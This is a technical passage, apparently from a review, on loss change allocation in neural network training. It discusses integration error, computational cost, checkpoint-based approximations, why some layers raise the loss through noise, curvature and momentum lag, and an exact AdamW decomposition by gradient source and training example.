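|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD without momentum | −4,250% | −0.27% |
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | −171% | 0.001% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | −75% | 0.004% |
| MNIST, LeNet, SGD | −275% | 0.02% |
| MNIST, LeNet, Adam | −499% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, SGD | −1,190% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, Adam | −924% | 0.05% |
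| CIFAR-10, AllCNN, SGD | −1,372% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN, Adam | −973% | 0.07% |

For ResNet-20 with SGD, the first-order allocations added up to almost thirteen times the real fall in loss. That would put the final loss far below zero, which is impossible for this kind of loss. The average first-order error per step was about 0.010, roughly fifteen times the average progress per step. With Simpson's rule, the average error was 0.000014.

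All the first-order errors are in the same direction, and Lan and colleagues link this to positive curvature. To second order, the change in loss is

$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

and the first-order estimate leaves out the last term. If the curvature along the step is positive, so is that term, and the loss ends up higher than the slope at the start predicts. The first-order estimate therefore makes helpful steps look more helpful and harmful steps look less harmful. The errors pile up over thousands of steps instead of cancelling.

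The first-order estimate can greatly exaggerate the fall in loss when a parameter bounces across a valley. For example, with the loss $\tfrac12x^2$ and a learning rate of 1.9, one step of gradient descent from $x = 1$ lands at −0.9, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405. The first-order estimate multiplies the starting slope of 1 by the movement of −1.9 and gives a fall of 1.9, twenty times the real one. With a learning rate of 2, the parameter would jump between 1 and −1 forever and the loss would never change, but the estimate would give a fall of 2 at every step. Cohen and colleagues found that real networks often train near this threshold.

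Minibatch noise makes the problem worse by lengthening the steps. The fully connected network without momentum, which has the largest error in the table, used a learning rate of 0.5, and the version with a momentum of 0.9 used 0.05. A steady gradient eventually moves the parameters equally far per step in both, but momentum averages out much of the noise. The missing term grows with the square of the step. If the gradients were pure noise, momentum would make the average squared step 19 times smaller, and the measured error was about 25 times smaller with momentum.

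Scaling all the first-order allocations down by the same factor to match the true total would not correct them, because the missing term is not the same fraction of every parameter's allocation. First-order allocations overstate progress more for parameters that move along steeply curved directions.

The first-order estimate can be much more accurate than this. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) split the loss change at each step among training examples. For single updates of GPT-2, the relative error was generally below 10% at first order and below 4% with the curvature term included. They argue that such approximations work because learning rates are typically small. Still, Ruscio and colleagues found a language-model update for which the first-order estimate had the wrong sign, so it is safer to measure the error than to assume it is small. Measuring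 it requires only the evaluation loss before and after the step, which takes less compute than another gradient.

### Running time and storage

Computing gradients on the evaluation set takes most of the time. If this set is $N$ times as large as a minibatch, each gradient takes about $N$ times as long as an ordinary training step. On one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, Lan and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds per gradient over the full training set for the fully connected network and 9 seconds for ResNet-20. With two gradients per step, each step took 18 to 20 seconds for ResNet-20 and 36 to 42 seconds for AllCNN, which has 1.4 million parameters. Running 5,000 steps of ResNet-20 would therefore take more than a day on one card, and Lan and colleagues spread the work over four.

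Storing one number for every parameter at every step took 1.2 megabytes per step for ResNet-20, or 6 gigabytes for the run. A model with 1.7 billion parameters would need about 7 gigabytes per step. Saving only the sums for each head and layer solves the storage problem, but the analyst can't regroup the parameters later.

A gradient over the full training set is impractical to compute for a large language model. EuroLLM-1.7B was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and a single gradient over all of them would take about as much compute as training the model.

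### Using less data

Lan and colleagues left open how well a subset of the training data could replace the full set. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, tried using a subset with transformers that translate between German and English. At every update they computed the gradient on a new minibatch and multiplied it by the change in the parameters. They averaged the results over 15 updates and stored one value for each layer, embedding matrix and output matrix. The extra gradient doubled the training time. Because the new minibatch was separate from the one used for the update, the method avoids the bias that Benzing found in Synaptic Intelligence.

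To test the sampling, Zhu and colleagues trained on only 10,000 sentences, few enough to compute the gradient on all of them at every update. They ranked the modules by their share of the loss change, once with sampled gradients and once with full ones. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.905, so about 95% of module pairs came in the same order. This supports conclusions about which modules contributed more than others, but it is only weak evidence of how much each contributed, since a ranking can stay the same while the values behind it change a great deal. The comparison also would not reveal errors due to curvature, because Zhu and colleagues define the allocation by the first-order formula.

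A fixed evaluation set is often better than a new sample at every step. If the analyst uses the same million tokens throughout, Simpson's rule splits the loss change on those tokens with only a small numerical error, and the analyst can still check the allocations against the measured loss change. With new samples, each allocation is an estimate for the whole corpus, but the allocations no longer add up over time to the loss change on any one set of data. However, the loss on a fixed set may not follow the loss on the rest of the corpus. If the set is as large as a minibatch, Simpson's rule adds two gradients to the one that training already needs, which roughly triples the computation.

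### Using fewer steps

Tripling the cost is still too expensive for a large training run, and outside researchers usually have only the checkpoints a developer has released. They can compute a similar quantity from these checkpoints, but it is not the allocation along the steps that training actually took.

| Quantity | What it requires | What the parts add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation along the real steps | The parameters before and after every step | The loss change over any stretch of training |
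| Allocation along a straight line between checkpoints | The parameters at both checkpoints | The loss change between those checkpoints |
| Allocation over a simulated update | The parameters and optimiser state at one checkpoint, and a training batch | The loss change from one update that was not part of the original run |

Only an allocation along the real training steps can show that a parameter lowered the loss and later raised it again. Suppose the two-parameter model starts at (0.5, 0.5). In three steps, $a$ rises to 1, then $b$ rises to 0.8, then $a$ falls back to 0.5. Along these steps, $a$ lowers the loss by 0.15625 and then raises it by 0.16, while $b$ lowers it by 0.105. An allocation along the straight line from the first point to the last assigns the whole loss change of −0.10125 to $b$ and nothing to $a$, because $a$ ends where it started. Both splits have the same sum, so comparing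 that sum with the measured loss change would not reveal the difference.

A straight line is better suited to comparing two finished models. In *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an image-enlarging network to remove blur and noise as well. They integrated at 100 points along the line between the two versions and looked for filters, small blocks of weights, whose allocations had much larger absolute values for blurred images than for images with other defects. Masking the top 1% of these filters removed the network's ability to deblur but not its ability to remove noise, so the method had found weights that the fine-tuned network depends on. However, absolute values measure a filter's importance, not whether it lowered the loss. Xie and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the starting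 model and the path, and they recommend a starting model close to the final one.

When checkpoints are closer together, the straight line between them is closer to the real path. Kangaslahti and colleagues analysed a language model with 40 million parameters at intervals of 200 steps. They approximated the straight-line split by multiplying the gradient at the start of each interval by the movement over the interval and adding a correction for curvature. They say the two main obstacles to using their method on larger models are the need for frequent checkpoints and the computation required to find the Hessian directions it uses.

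Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much accuracy is lost when checkpoints are widely spaced. They studied how far each training example moves a model towards its final parameters, rather than the loss. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, they compared exact values with an approximation that holds the parameters fixed at the most recent checkpoint for the next 1,000 steps. The correlation was 0.62 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000.

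If loss allocations behave similarly, checkpoints are least reliable early in training, when some of the most interesting changes happen. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so steps 1,000 to 2,000 run from roughly 2.1 to 4.2 billion tokens into training. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their own models over an overlapping range, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

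Simulating a single update avoids having to split the loss change along the long line between checkpoints. The analyst loads a checkpoint, draws a training batch, runs one optimiser update and splits the resulting loss change. For Adam, the checkpoint has to include the running averages of the gradients and their squares. Without them, Adam would start both averages at zero, as on the first step of training, and move almost every parameter by the full learning rate.

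*ExPLAIND* used simulated updates to study which parts of EuroLLM-1.7B were learning at different stages of training. For each of 37 checkpoints, the researchers drew a batch of 3,072 sequences of 4,096 tokens, with the same language mix as the original training, and made one update. They then split the resulting loss change on a separate batch, using 100 integration points. Each checkpoint took about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100, so all 37 would take a little over nine hours. The mean loss change from the training batch was $-6.05\times10^{-4}$, and the sum of the parts differed from it by an average of $4.46\times10^{-8}$, less than a hundredth of a per cent.

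*ExPLAIND* uses many more integration points than Simpson's rule because of an earlier test on small models. For a transformer that learned addition modulo 113, a decomposition with 10 points per step reproduced only 75% of the model's predictions, while one with 100 points reproduced all of them. For two image classifiers, 10 points were enough to reproduce over 99% of predictions. Fewer points may be enough for a single simulated update, because small errors cannot build up as they can over the whole training runs that these decompositions cover.

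The tiny error for EuroLLM means that the integration was accurate, but it does not show that one simulated update resembles the thousands of real updates around it. If the mean loss change is in nats per token, as is usual, 100,000 such updates would lower the loss by 60 nats, several times the loss of a model that guesses at random. The simulated change includes only the effect of the new batch, whereas a real step also includes the effects of optimiser history and weight decay, which can raise the loss. Simulated updates can therefore show which layers a fresh batch would improve at a given checkpoint, but adding them up would not give a reliable learning curve.

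Another way to save time is to follow the real run but analyse only some of its steps. *ExPLAIND* tested this on a small digit classifier by ranking the steps by how much each changed the loss on held-out data. With the lowest 40% dropped, the remaining steps still reproduced the model's predictions closely. This saves gradient calculations, but the ranking requires the loss before and after every step, so it can't be done with checkpoints alone. The total also leaves out the allocations from the dropped steps.

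Simulated updates can miss a transition that begins and ends between two checkpoints, and a straight line between those checkpoints would give only its net effect. If the optimiser state and the order of the training data are available, the analyst can instead restart from the last checkpoint before the transition and rerun the real steps. Allocating the loss change over a few thousand steps takes far less compute than doing so for the whole run, but the analyst first has to know roughly when the transition happened.

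## Why parameters and whole layers sometimes raise the loss

In the simplest kind of training, no parameter ever raises the loss. Suppose the optimiser uses the gradient of the full evaluation loss and takes infinitely small steps. In a short time $dt$, parameter $i$ moves by $-g_i\,dt$, so its allocation is

$$A_i = g_i \times (-g_i\,dt) = -g_i^2\,dt$$

If each parameter moves directly against its own slope, its allocation can be negative or zero but never positive. The same is true of a layer's allocation, which is the sum of its parameters' allocations. Adam without its running average of gradients would not change this, because dividing a slope by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Muon without momentum can move a single weight up its slope, because it rescales the gradient matrix so that all its singular values are equal, but the matrix as a whole still lowers the loss.

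In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes a similar baseline for ordinary training. It uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), measures the loss on the same minibatch that produced the update, and computes only the first-order estimate. Each parameter's allocation is then $-\eta$ times the square of its minibatch slope, so again no parameter raises the loss. Any positive allocation must come from something this baseline leaves out.

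| Source of hurting | How it can raise the loss | Present when Lan and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with SGD? |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatch noise | The sampled slope has the opposite sign to the slope on the evaluation set | Yes |
| Momentum | A parameter keeps moving after its slope has changed sign | Yes, 0.9 |
| Finite steps | A parameter crosses the bottom of a valley and climbs the other side | Yes, with a learning rate of 0.1 |
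| Weight decay | A weight shrinks towards zero whatever its slope | No |
| A different evaluation loss | An update lowers one loss and raises another | No, they split the training loss |

### Almost half of the parameters hurt at each step

Lan and colleagues measured the share of parameters that lowered the loss at each step, leaving out those with an allocation of exactly zero. The average share ranged from 50.2% for AllCNN with Adam to 57.8% for the fully connected MNIST network with SGD and momentum. For ResNet-20 with SGD it was 50.7%, and it stayed close to half even during the first 2,000 steps, when most of the learning took place. Most individual parameters lowered the loss at about half of the steps and raised it at the other half.

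Shah attributes these increases in loss mainly to minibatch noise. There are many ways to lower the loss on a small sample, but few of them also lower the loss on the whole training set. For most parameters, an update is only slightly more likely to lower the training loss than to raise it.

A simple model shows roughly how small that bias is. Suppose a parameter's true slope is $g$, and its minibatch slope has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. If steps are small and there is no momentum, the parameter helps with probability $\Phi(|g|/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. ResNet-20's unrounded share of 50.66% would mean that the noise is about 60 times as large as the true slope. The real run had momentum and large steps, so this is only a rough guide. But the share rose to 56.2% when Lan and colleagues used minibatches of 5,000 images, a tenth of the training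 set, as expected if noise matters. The share stayed between 50.3% and 51.6% across the learning rates, momentum values and batch sizes at which ResNet-20 still trained well.

Oscillation also pushes the share of weights that raise the loss at a given step towards a half. In ResNet-20 with SGD, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps, and its gradient changed sign every 9.5 steps. Lan and colleagues plotted two weights from the last layer between steps 50 and 200, the one that raised the loss most over that interval (a net allocation of +0.0034) and the one that lowered it most (−0.0030). Both oscillated across a valley whose bottom was slowly shifting. Such a weight lowers the loss on the way down, raises it when momentum carries the weight up the other side, and lowers it again after the weight turns round.

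The allocations vary widely in size. Lan and colleagues found that the tails of their distribution contributed about three times as much as they would if the allocations were Gaussian. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 3 for a Gaussian and averaged 2,141 for the allocations. Some of this is expected, because an allocation is a movement times a slope, and the product of two independent Gaussians has a kurtosis of 9. Pooling parameters whose typical slopes differ in size makes the tails even heavier.

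Because the tails are so heavy, the share of helping parameters is a poor measure of progress. In every layer of ResNet-20, the share was close to 50%, yet some layers lowered the loss over the whole run and others raised it.

### Layers that hurt over a whole run

Lan and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with SGD ten times and summed each layer's allocations over all 5,000 steps. The first and last layers had positive totals and all the others had negative ones, with p-values below $10^{-4}$ in each case. Chance can't explain this, because independent errors across a layer's many parameters and thousands of steps would largely cancel instead of giving the same sign in run after run.

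The first layer helped for the first few hundred steps and then hurt more and more. Freezing it at its random initial values brought its allocation to zero, but the other layers, especially the next two, helped less, and the final training loss was no better. Lan and colleagues also tried freezing the layer when its cumulative allocation reached its lowest point. Its total allocation was then negative, but the other layers again helped less, offsetting the gain. Reducing the first layer's learning rate tenfold hardly changed any layer's allocation. Freezing the layer did save some computation without making the result worse.

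Freezing the last layer lowered both training loss and test loss (p < 0.001 over ten runs). The neighbouring layers reduced the loss by less than before, but the improvement in the last layer's own allocation was larger than their combined decline. Training the last layer with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 had a similar effect.

When Lan and colleagues trained AllCNN with SGD, the last layer also had a positive allocation, meaning that its updates raised the loss overall, but this time freezing it made the final loss worse. A positive allocation therefore does not show that a network would do better with that layer frozen.

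With the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, a movement that raises the loss can still lead to a lower final loss. Suppose $a$ starts at −0.5 and $b$ at 0.5. First $b$ moves to 1, which raises the loss from 0.78 to 1.125. Then $a$ moves to 1, which lowers it to zero. The allocation to $b$ is +0.34, so $b$ counts as having hurt. But if $b$ had stayed at 0.5 and $a$ had made the same movement, the loss would have ended at 0.125. The movement in $b$ made the later movement in $a$ more effective. In a real network, freezing one layer also changes the gradients of the others, so they would not make the same movements.

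### The phase-lag hypothesis

To explain why a layer can move in the wrong direction for thousands of steps, Lan and colleagues propose that the last layer lags behind the others. They rule out noise and learning rate as the explanation because the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average. A layer's minibatch gradient therefore has a positive average dot product with its true gradient, so moving against the minibatch gradient should lower the loss.

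Their hypothesis starts from the oscillation described above. As a parameter swings across its valley, changes in the other parameters alter the valley's shape. Suppose the loss along one parameter is $\tfrac12 kx^2$, and $x$ moves from 0 to 1 while $k = 1$. Its allocation is +0.5. The other parameters then reduce $k$ to 0.5, which lowers the loss by 0.25 and gives them an allocation of −0.25. When $x$ returns to 0, the loss falls by the remaining 0.25. The loss is back where it started, but $x$ has a net allocation of +0.25. If a layer consistently lags behind the others in this way, it climbs while the valley is steep and descends after it has flattened, so its net allocation is positive.

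To test the idea, Lan and colleagues varied the age of the gradients used to update the last layer. With a momentum of $\beta$, the gradients in an update are on average $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps old, which is 9 steps for the usual value of 0.9. A momentum of $n/(n+1)$ therefore gives a delay of $n$ steps. They trained ResNet-20 with delays from 0 to 9 in the last layer and kept all the other layers at 9. As the delay fell, the last layer went from raising the loss to lowering it a great deal, and its total allocation changed almost linearly. The other layers helped less, and eventually the ones next to the last layer had positive allocations. According to the summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the network's overall performance did not change.

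This result fits the hypothesis, but the experiment may have changed the step size as well as the delay. In the usual form of momentum, a steady gradient $g$ eventually moves the parameters by $\eta g/(1-\beta)$ per step, which is $\eta g(n+1)$ when $\beta = n/(n+1)$. Reducing the delay from 9 to 0 without adjusting the learning rate therefore makes the layer's long-run steps ten times smaller. Because the step size also changes linearly with $n$, either change could explain a near-linear response.

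The delay probably matters, judging by the experiment with a slower last layer. A learning rate of 0.01 with a momentum of 0.9 gives the same long-run step size as a learning rate of 0.1 with no momentum, but the delays are 9 and 0. With momentum, the layers' allocations looked much like those of the frozen run, where the last layer's allocation is zero. Without momentum, the last layer reduced the loss a lot. However, Lan and colleagues designed these two experiments for other purposes. A cleaner test would vary the momentum and adjust the learning rate to keep $\eta/(1-\beta)$ constant.

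### Noise and curvature can do it too

Lan and colleagues' argument for ruling out noise and learning rate covers only the first-order part of the allocation. Elsewhere in their paper, they list steps that are too large for the curvature as one reason a parameter might raise the loss, and the same reason can apply to a layer.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives the expected loss change for a whole network after one step of SGD. The formula includes a term that combines noise with curvature, and the paper notes that the loss may rise if the step is more than twice the optimal size. The formula can be split by layer using the rule from the straight segment. The derivation below takes this approach and is not a published result.

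Let the minibatch gradient be $g + \xi$, where $g$ is the gradient of the full training loss and the noise $\xi$ has an average of zero and a covariance matrix $C$. One step moves the parameters by $\delta = -\eta(g+\xi)$. To second order, the allocation to layer $l$ is

$$A_l \approx g_l\cdot\delta_l + \tfrac12\,\delta_l\cdot(H\delta)_l$$

where the subscript picks out the entries that belong to the layer. Averaging over minibatches gives

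$$\mathbb{E}[A_l] \approx -\eta\,|g_l|^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\Big[g_l\cdot(Hg)_l + \mathrm{tr}\,(HC)_{ll}\Big]$$

Here $(HC)_{ll}$ is the layer's own block of the matrix $HC$, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of that block's diagonal entries. Summing over all layers gives the formula of McCandlish and colleagues.

The first term is the one Lan and colleagues had in mind, and it is never positive. The second describes how far the step overshoots even without noise. The third remains when the layer's gradient is zero. If the layer's parameters are already at a minimum of the loss, random movement will raise the loss on average.

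Noise greatly reduces the step size at which hurting begins. Consider a single parameter with curvature $h$, slope $g$ and noise variance $s^2$, and ignore its interactions with the others. It hurts on average when

$$\eta > \frac{2g^2}{h\,(g^2+s^2)}$$

Without noise, the threshold is $2/h$. If the noise is ten times as large as the slope, the threshold is 101 times lower.

A layer can keep raising the loss over a whole run only if movements in other layers keep bringing the loss down again, so a positive expected allocation at one step is not enough to explain the harm. If the layer did not interact with the others, each harmful step would move it further up its own valley, where the slope is steeper. The first term would then grow until it balanced the third, and the cumulative allocation could never exceed the height the layer had climbed.

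This can happen with only two parameters. In this example, the loss is $\tfrac12(x^2+xy+y^2)$, and training uses plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of variance 1 added only to the slope of $x$. The parameters eventually jitter around the minimum, and the average loss settles at about 0.026. The formula is exact because the loss is quadratic, and the average allocations per step are as follows.

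| Term | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-\eta\lvert g_l\rvert^2$ | −0.00462 | −0.00072 |
| Overshoot without noise | +0.00027 | +0.00007 |
| Noise and curvature | +0.00500 | 0 |
| Total | +0.00065 | −0.00065 |

After 1,000 steps without momentum, $x$ has raised the loss by 0.65 and $y$ has lowered it by 0.65, although the average loss has not changed. When noise pushes $x$ up the wall of its valley, the slope along $y$ changes and $y$ starts to move, which makes the wall gentler before $x$ comes back down. Lan and colleagues describe the same process, so their picture of the valley may well be right. But the process can also arise from noise and a finite learning rate alone, which their argument does not rule out.

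When two interacting parameters move around a closed loop, the total loss change is zero, but Green's theorem shows that one parameter can be allocated a net increase in loss and the other an equal decrease. A layer can therefore keep raising the loss as long as the parameters tend to circulate in one direction and the layers interact.

### Does this happen in real networks?

The first-order errors that Lan and colleagues measured suggest that curvature is large enough to make a whole layer raise the loss. For ResNet-20 with SGD, the loss fell by only about 8% of the first-order total, so curvature offset about 92% of the first-order gain. A layer raises the loss over the whole run if curvature offsets more than 100% of that layer's first-order gain, so its percentage would only have to be slightly higher than the network's. The table gives the same calculation for the other networks whose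 layer totals Lan and colleagues describe.

| Network and optimiser | First-order gain taken back by curvature | Layers that hurt over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 63% | None |
| MNIST, LeNet, SGD | 73% | None |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, SGD | 92% | First and last |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, Adam | 90% | First; last two in some runs |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN, SGD | 93% | Last |
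| CIFAR-10, AllCNN, Adam | 91% | None |

The two networks in which curvature took back the least had no hurting layers. But the percentage for the whole network isn't enough to tell whether any of its layers hurt, since curvature took back 91% in AllCNN with Adam and all of its layers still helped. That would require the percentage for each layer, which Lan and colleagues could have computed from their data but did not report.

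Layers also raised the loss in two smaller experiments. The last layer did so in a ResNet trained on MNIST, so the greater difficulty of CIFAR-10 doesn't fully explain the effect. Several layers did so in two networks modelled on VGG, an older design without shortcut connections between layers, so the effect doesn't require those connections.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, measured overshoot in networks trained without momentum. They tested how the loss would change if they applied only the part of each SGD step along the direction of greatest curvature, averaging over ten minibatches. At half its usual length, this part lowered the loss by about 2% in a small convolutional network and 0.5% in a ResNet-32. At twice its usual length, it raised the loss by 2.1% and 3%, respectively. The usual step was close to the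 point where moving in this direction stops lowering the loss. These directions span the whole network rather than a single layer, but a layer whose parameters lie mostly along them would overshoot in the same way.

The noise also tends to be largest in the directions where it raises the loss most. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) discusses an approximation in which gradient noise is concentrated along directions of high curvature and grows with the loss. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), which is about large language models, shows that the effect of noise on the loss depends on assumptions of this kind. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 and each of 99 others has a curvature of 1. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, $\mathrm{tr}(HC)$ is about 25 times as large as when the same total variance is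 spread evenly.

Larger batches reduce the noise. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the noise variance along the sharpest direction was inversely proportional to the batch size in small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained with small batches also settled in regions with lower curvature than those trained on the full data, which partly offsets the extra noise.

Momentum complicates the formula without removing this effect. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives second-order expressions for how training changes a network's predictions. With SGD, the expected prediction includes a term that multiplies the covariance of the minibatch noise by the curvature of the prediction. With momentum, the formula has the same structure but weights past steps differently. The theory applies to whole networks and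 excludes ReLU, which Lan and colleagues used in their networks.

Batch normalisation may also be a cause. It rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current minibatch, so each example's loss depends on which other examples are in the batch. The average minibatch gradient therefore generally differs from the gradient of the full training loss, and even the first-order term can be positive. ResNet-20 and AllCNN used batch normalisation, unlike the fully connected MNIST network, in which every layer lowered the loss.

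### Oscillation without noise

Hurting can also persist without noise or momentum when full-batch gradient descent keeps the largest curvature near $2/\eta$. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, after *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) explains that the parameters' jumps across the valley grow when the curvature is above this threshold. The growing jumps cause the parameters to drift slowly towards lower curvature, which makes the jumps shrink again.

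The jumping parameter has a positive total allocation over one such cycle. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 Sx^2$, the learning rate is 1, and the curvature $S$ depends on a second parameter. While $S$ is 2.1, each step reverses the sign of $x$ and makes it 10% larger. By the time $x^2$ has grown from 0.01 to 1, the allocation to $x$ is +1.04. The second parameter then lowers $S$ to 1.9, which gives it an allocation of −0.10. The jumps shrink until $x^2$ is back at 0.01, which lowers the loss by 0.94, and $S$ then returns to 2.1, which raises the loss by 0.001. Over the whole cycle, the allocation is about +0.1 to $x$ and −0.1 to the second parameter. If the two parameters were in different layers, the layer containing $x$ would have a positive allocation over each cycle for as long as the cycles continued.

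*The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026) measured how much of the first-order gain is lost in this regime. Lee and Lee trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch versions of 13 optimisers, at five learning rates each, and split every loss change exactly into the first-order gain and the amount lost to curvature. When the ratio of the second to the first is 1, the loss does not change. Across the optimisers, the median ratio had an upper limit near 1. The older measure, based on the largest curvature and the learning rate, reached 21 times its theoretical limit for one optimiser, because updates do not always follow the direction of largest curvature. Lee and Lee did not split their results by layer, but when the ratio for the whole network is close to 1, small differences between layers are enough to put some layers above 1.

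*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) offers another theory close to the phase-lag idea. It explains why networks keep moving long after their performance has stopped improving, through the combination of noise, curvature and the optimiser's settings. For linear regression, its equations contain probability currents, which means the parameters and their velocities tend to circulate instead of just jittering at random. The paper also tests its predictions on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. It does not allocate loss to layers, but one layer needs this kind of circulation to keep raising the loss while another keeps lowering it.

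Movement that raises the loss may still be useful. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), SGD stopped making progress when it could move only along the directions of highest curvature. When it could move only along the other directions, the loss fell as it did with ordinary SGD, but training often became unstable at larger learning rates. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that random movement along the high-curvature directions lowers the curvature. Loss change allocation does not count this benefit because it records only the immediate effect on the loss. This might be why freezing the AllCNN layer that raised the loss made the result worse, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

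### Replications and missing experiments

No independent group appears to have repeated the ResNet-20 experiment. In the closest study, Zhu and colleagues examined translation transformers and reported no layer that raised the loss over the whole run. This is weak evidence that transformers lack such layers, because Zhu and colleagues used the first-order formula, which leaves out the curvature that might cause a layer to raise the loss.

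Shah suggested starting from the baseline in which nothing raises the loss and adding one complication at a time. For ResNet-20, this could mean training it without momentum, then with much larger batches, then with smaller steps, and summing the allocations for each layer every time. If the first and last layers still raise the loss without momentum, the delay momentum causes cannot be the whole explanation. If they still raise it with full-batch gradients, noise is not necessary either. Lan and colleagues trained one network without momentum, the fully connected MNIST classifier, but did not report its layer totals. Ruscio and colleagues have since directly measured momentum's contribution in language models.

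## Separating momentum, weight decay and training examples

An AdamW update adds three movements: one from the current minibatch's gradient, one from the gradients of earlier minibatches, and one from weight decay. A parameter's allocation is its movement times the loss's average slope with respect to it along the step, so multiplying that slope by each of the three movements shows how much each source changed the loss.

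In the two-parameter example, the average slopes along the step were −0.311 for $a$ and −0.352 for $b$. Suppose the movements of 0.5 and 0.3 came from the following sources.

| Source | Movement of $a$ | Loss change through $a$ | Movement of $b$ | Loss change through $b$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier gradients | +0.30 | −0.09338 | +0.36 | −0.12675 | −0.22013 |
| Current gradient | +0.22 | −0.06848 | −0.04 | +0.01408 | −0.05439 |
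| Weight decay | −0.02 | +0.00623 | −0.02 | +0.00704 | +0.01327 |
| Total | +0.50 | −0.15563 | +0.30 | −0.10563 | −0.26125 |

Overall, the change in $b$ lowers the loss, but the current gradient's contribution to that change raises it, as can happen when a noisy minibatch gives the wrong slope. The total allocation to $b$ would not show these opposing effects.

### The exact formula for AdamW

Adam's first moment is a weighted sum of all the gradients so far. Number the steps from 1, and let $g_{i,j}$ be the minibatch gradient for parameter $j$ at step $i$. Its weight in the update at step $t$ is

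$$w_{t,i} = \eta_t\,\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,t-i}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}$$

*ExPLAIND* proves an exact decomposition of a model's predictions on this basis and extends it to the loss. If $\bar G_{t,j}$ is the average slope of the evaluation loss along step $t$, the allocation to parameter $j$ is

$$A_{t,j} = -\bar G_{t,j}\Bigg[\underbrace{\frac{w_{t,t}\,g_{t,j}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\epsilon}}_{\text{current gradient}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i<t}\frac{w_{t,i}\,g_{i,j}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\epsilon}}_{\text{earlier gradients}} + \underbrace{\eta_t\lambda\,\theta_{t,j}}_{\text{weight decay}}\Bigg]$$

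Adding this up over the parameters of one attention head gives the head's allocation, still divided into the three sources.

A minibatch gradient is an average over examples, so the split can go one level further. If example $k$ was one of $B$ examples in the minibatch at step $i$, and $\ell_k$ is its loss, its contribution to $A_{t,j}$ is

$$-\bar G_{t,j}\,\frac{w_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\epsilon}\cdot\frac1B\,\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial\theta_j}(\theta_i)$$

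An example therefore keeps changing the loss after training has moved on to other data. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, about 35% of its total weight falls on updates ten or more steps later. Its gradient is fixed at step $i$, but the slope $\bar G_{t,j}$ changes with each step $t$, so the same example can lower the loss at first and raise it a few steps later.

The formula omits each example's effect on Adam's average of squared gradients, $\hat v_t$, which also scales the movements from all the other gradients. An example with a huge gradient raises this average and makes later steps smaller. Because the formula treats the average as given, it attributes none of the resulting change in loss to that example.

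*ExPLAIND* also covers stochastic gradient descent with momentum. If the optimiser adds weight decay to the gradient, the decay also accumulates in the momentum, so the weight-decay term depends on the parameters' earlier values as well as their current ones.

### A network as a sum over its training examples

The theorem builds on the exact path kernel, which Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, derived for gradient descent on the full training set. A kernel machine is an older kind of model that predicts by comparing a new input with every training example:

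$$f(x) = b + \sum_k a_k\,K(x, x_k)$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $a_k$ sets how strongly and in which direction example $k$ affects the prediction. For a trained neural network, the kernel compares gradients, so two inputs are similar if the same small parameter changes would affect the network's outputs for both. An example that changed the parameters therefore also changed the predictions for similar inputs. This similarity can differ from ordinary distance. In a test with three clusters of artificial data, Bell and colleagues found that an example's kernel value was not proportional to its distance from the test point.

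The formula is exact because it keeps the training gradient fixed during each step and averages the gradient for the new input along the segment. The optimiser computes the training gradient once, at the start of the step, while the gradient for the new input changes as the parameters move. Earlier versions assumed infinitely small steps and used the starting gradient for both, which gives a first-order estimate. For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the kernel's predictions closely matched the network's with 200 integration points but not with one.

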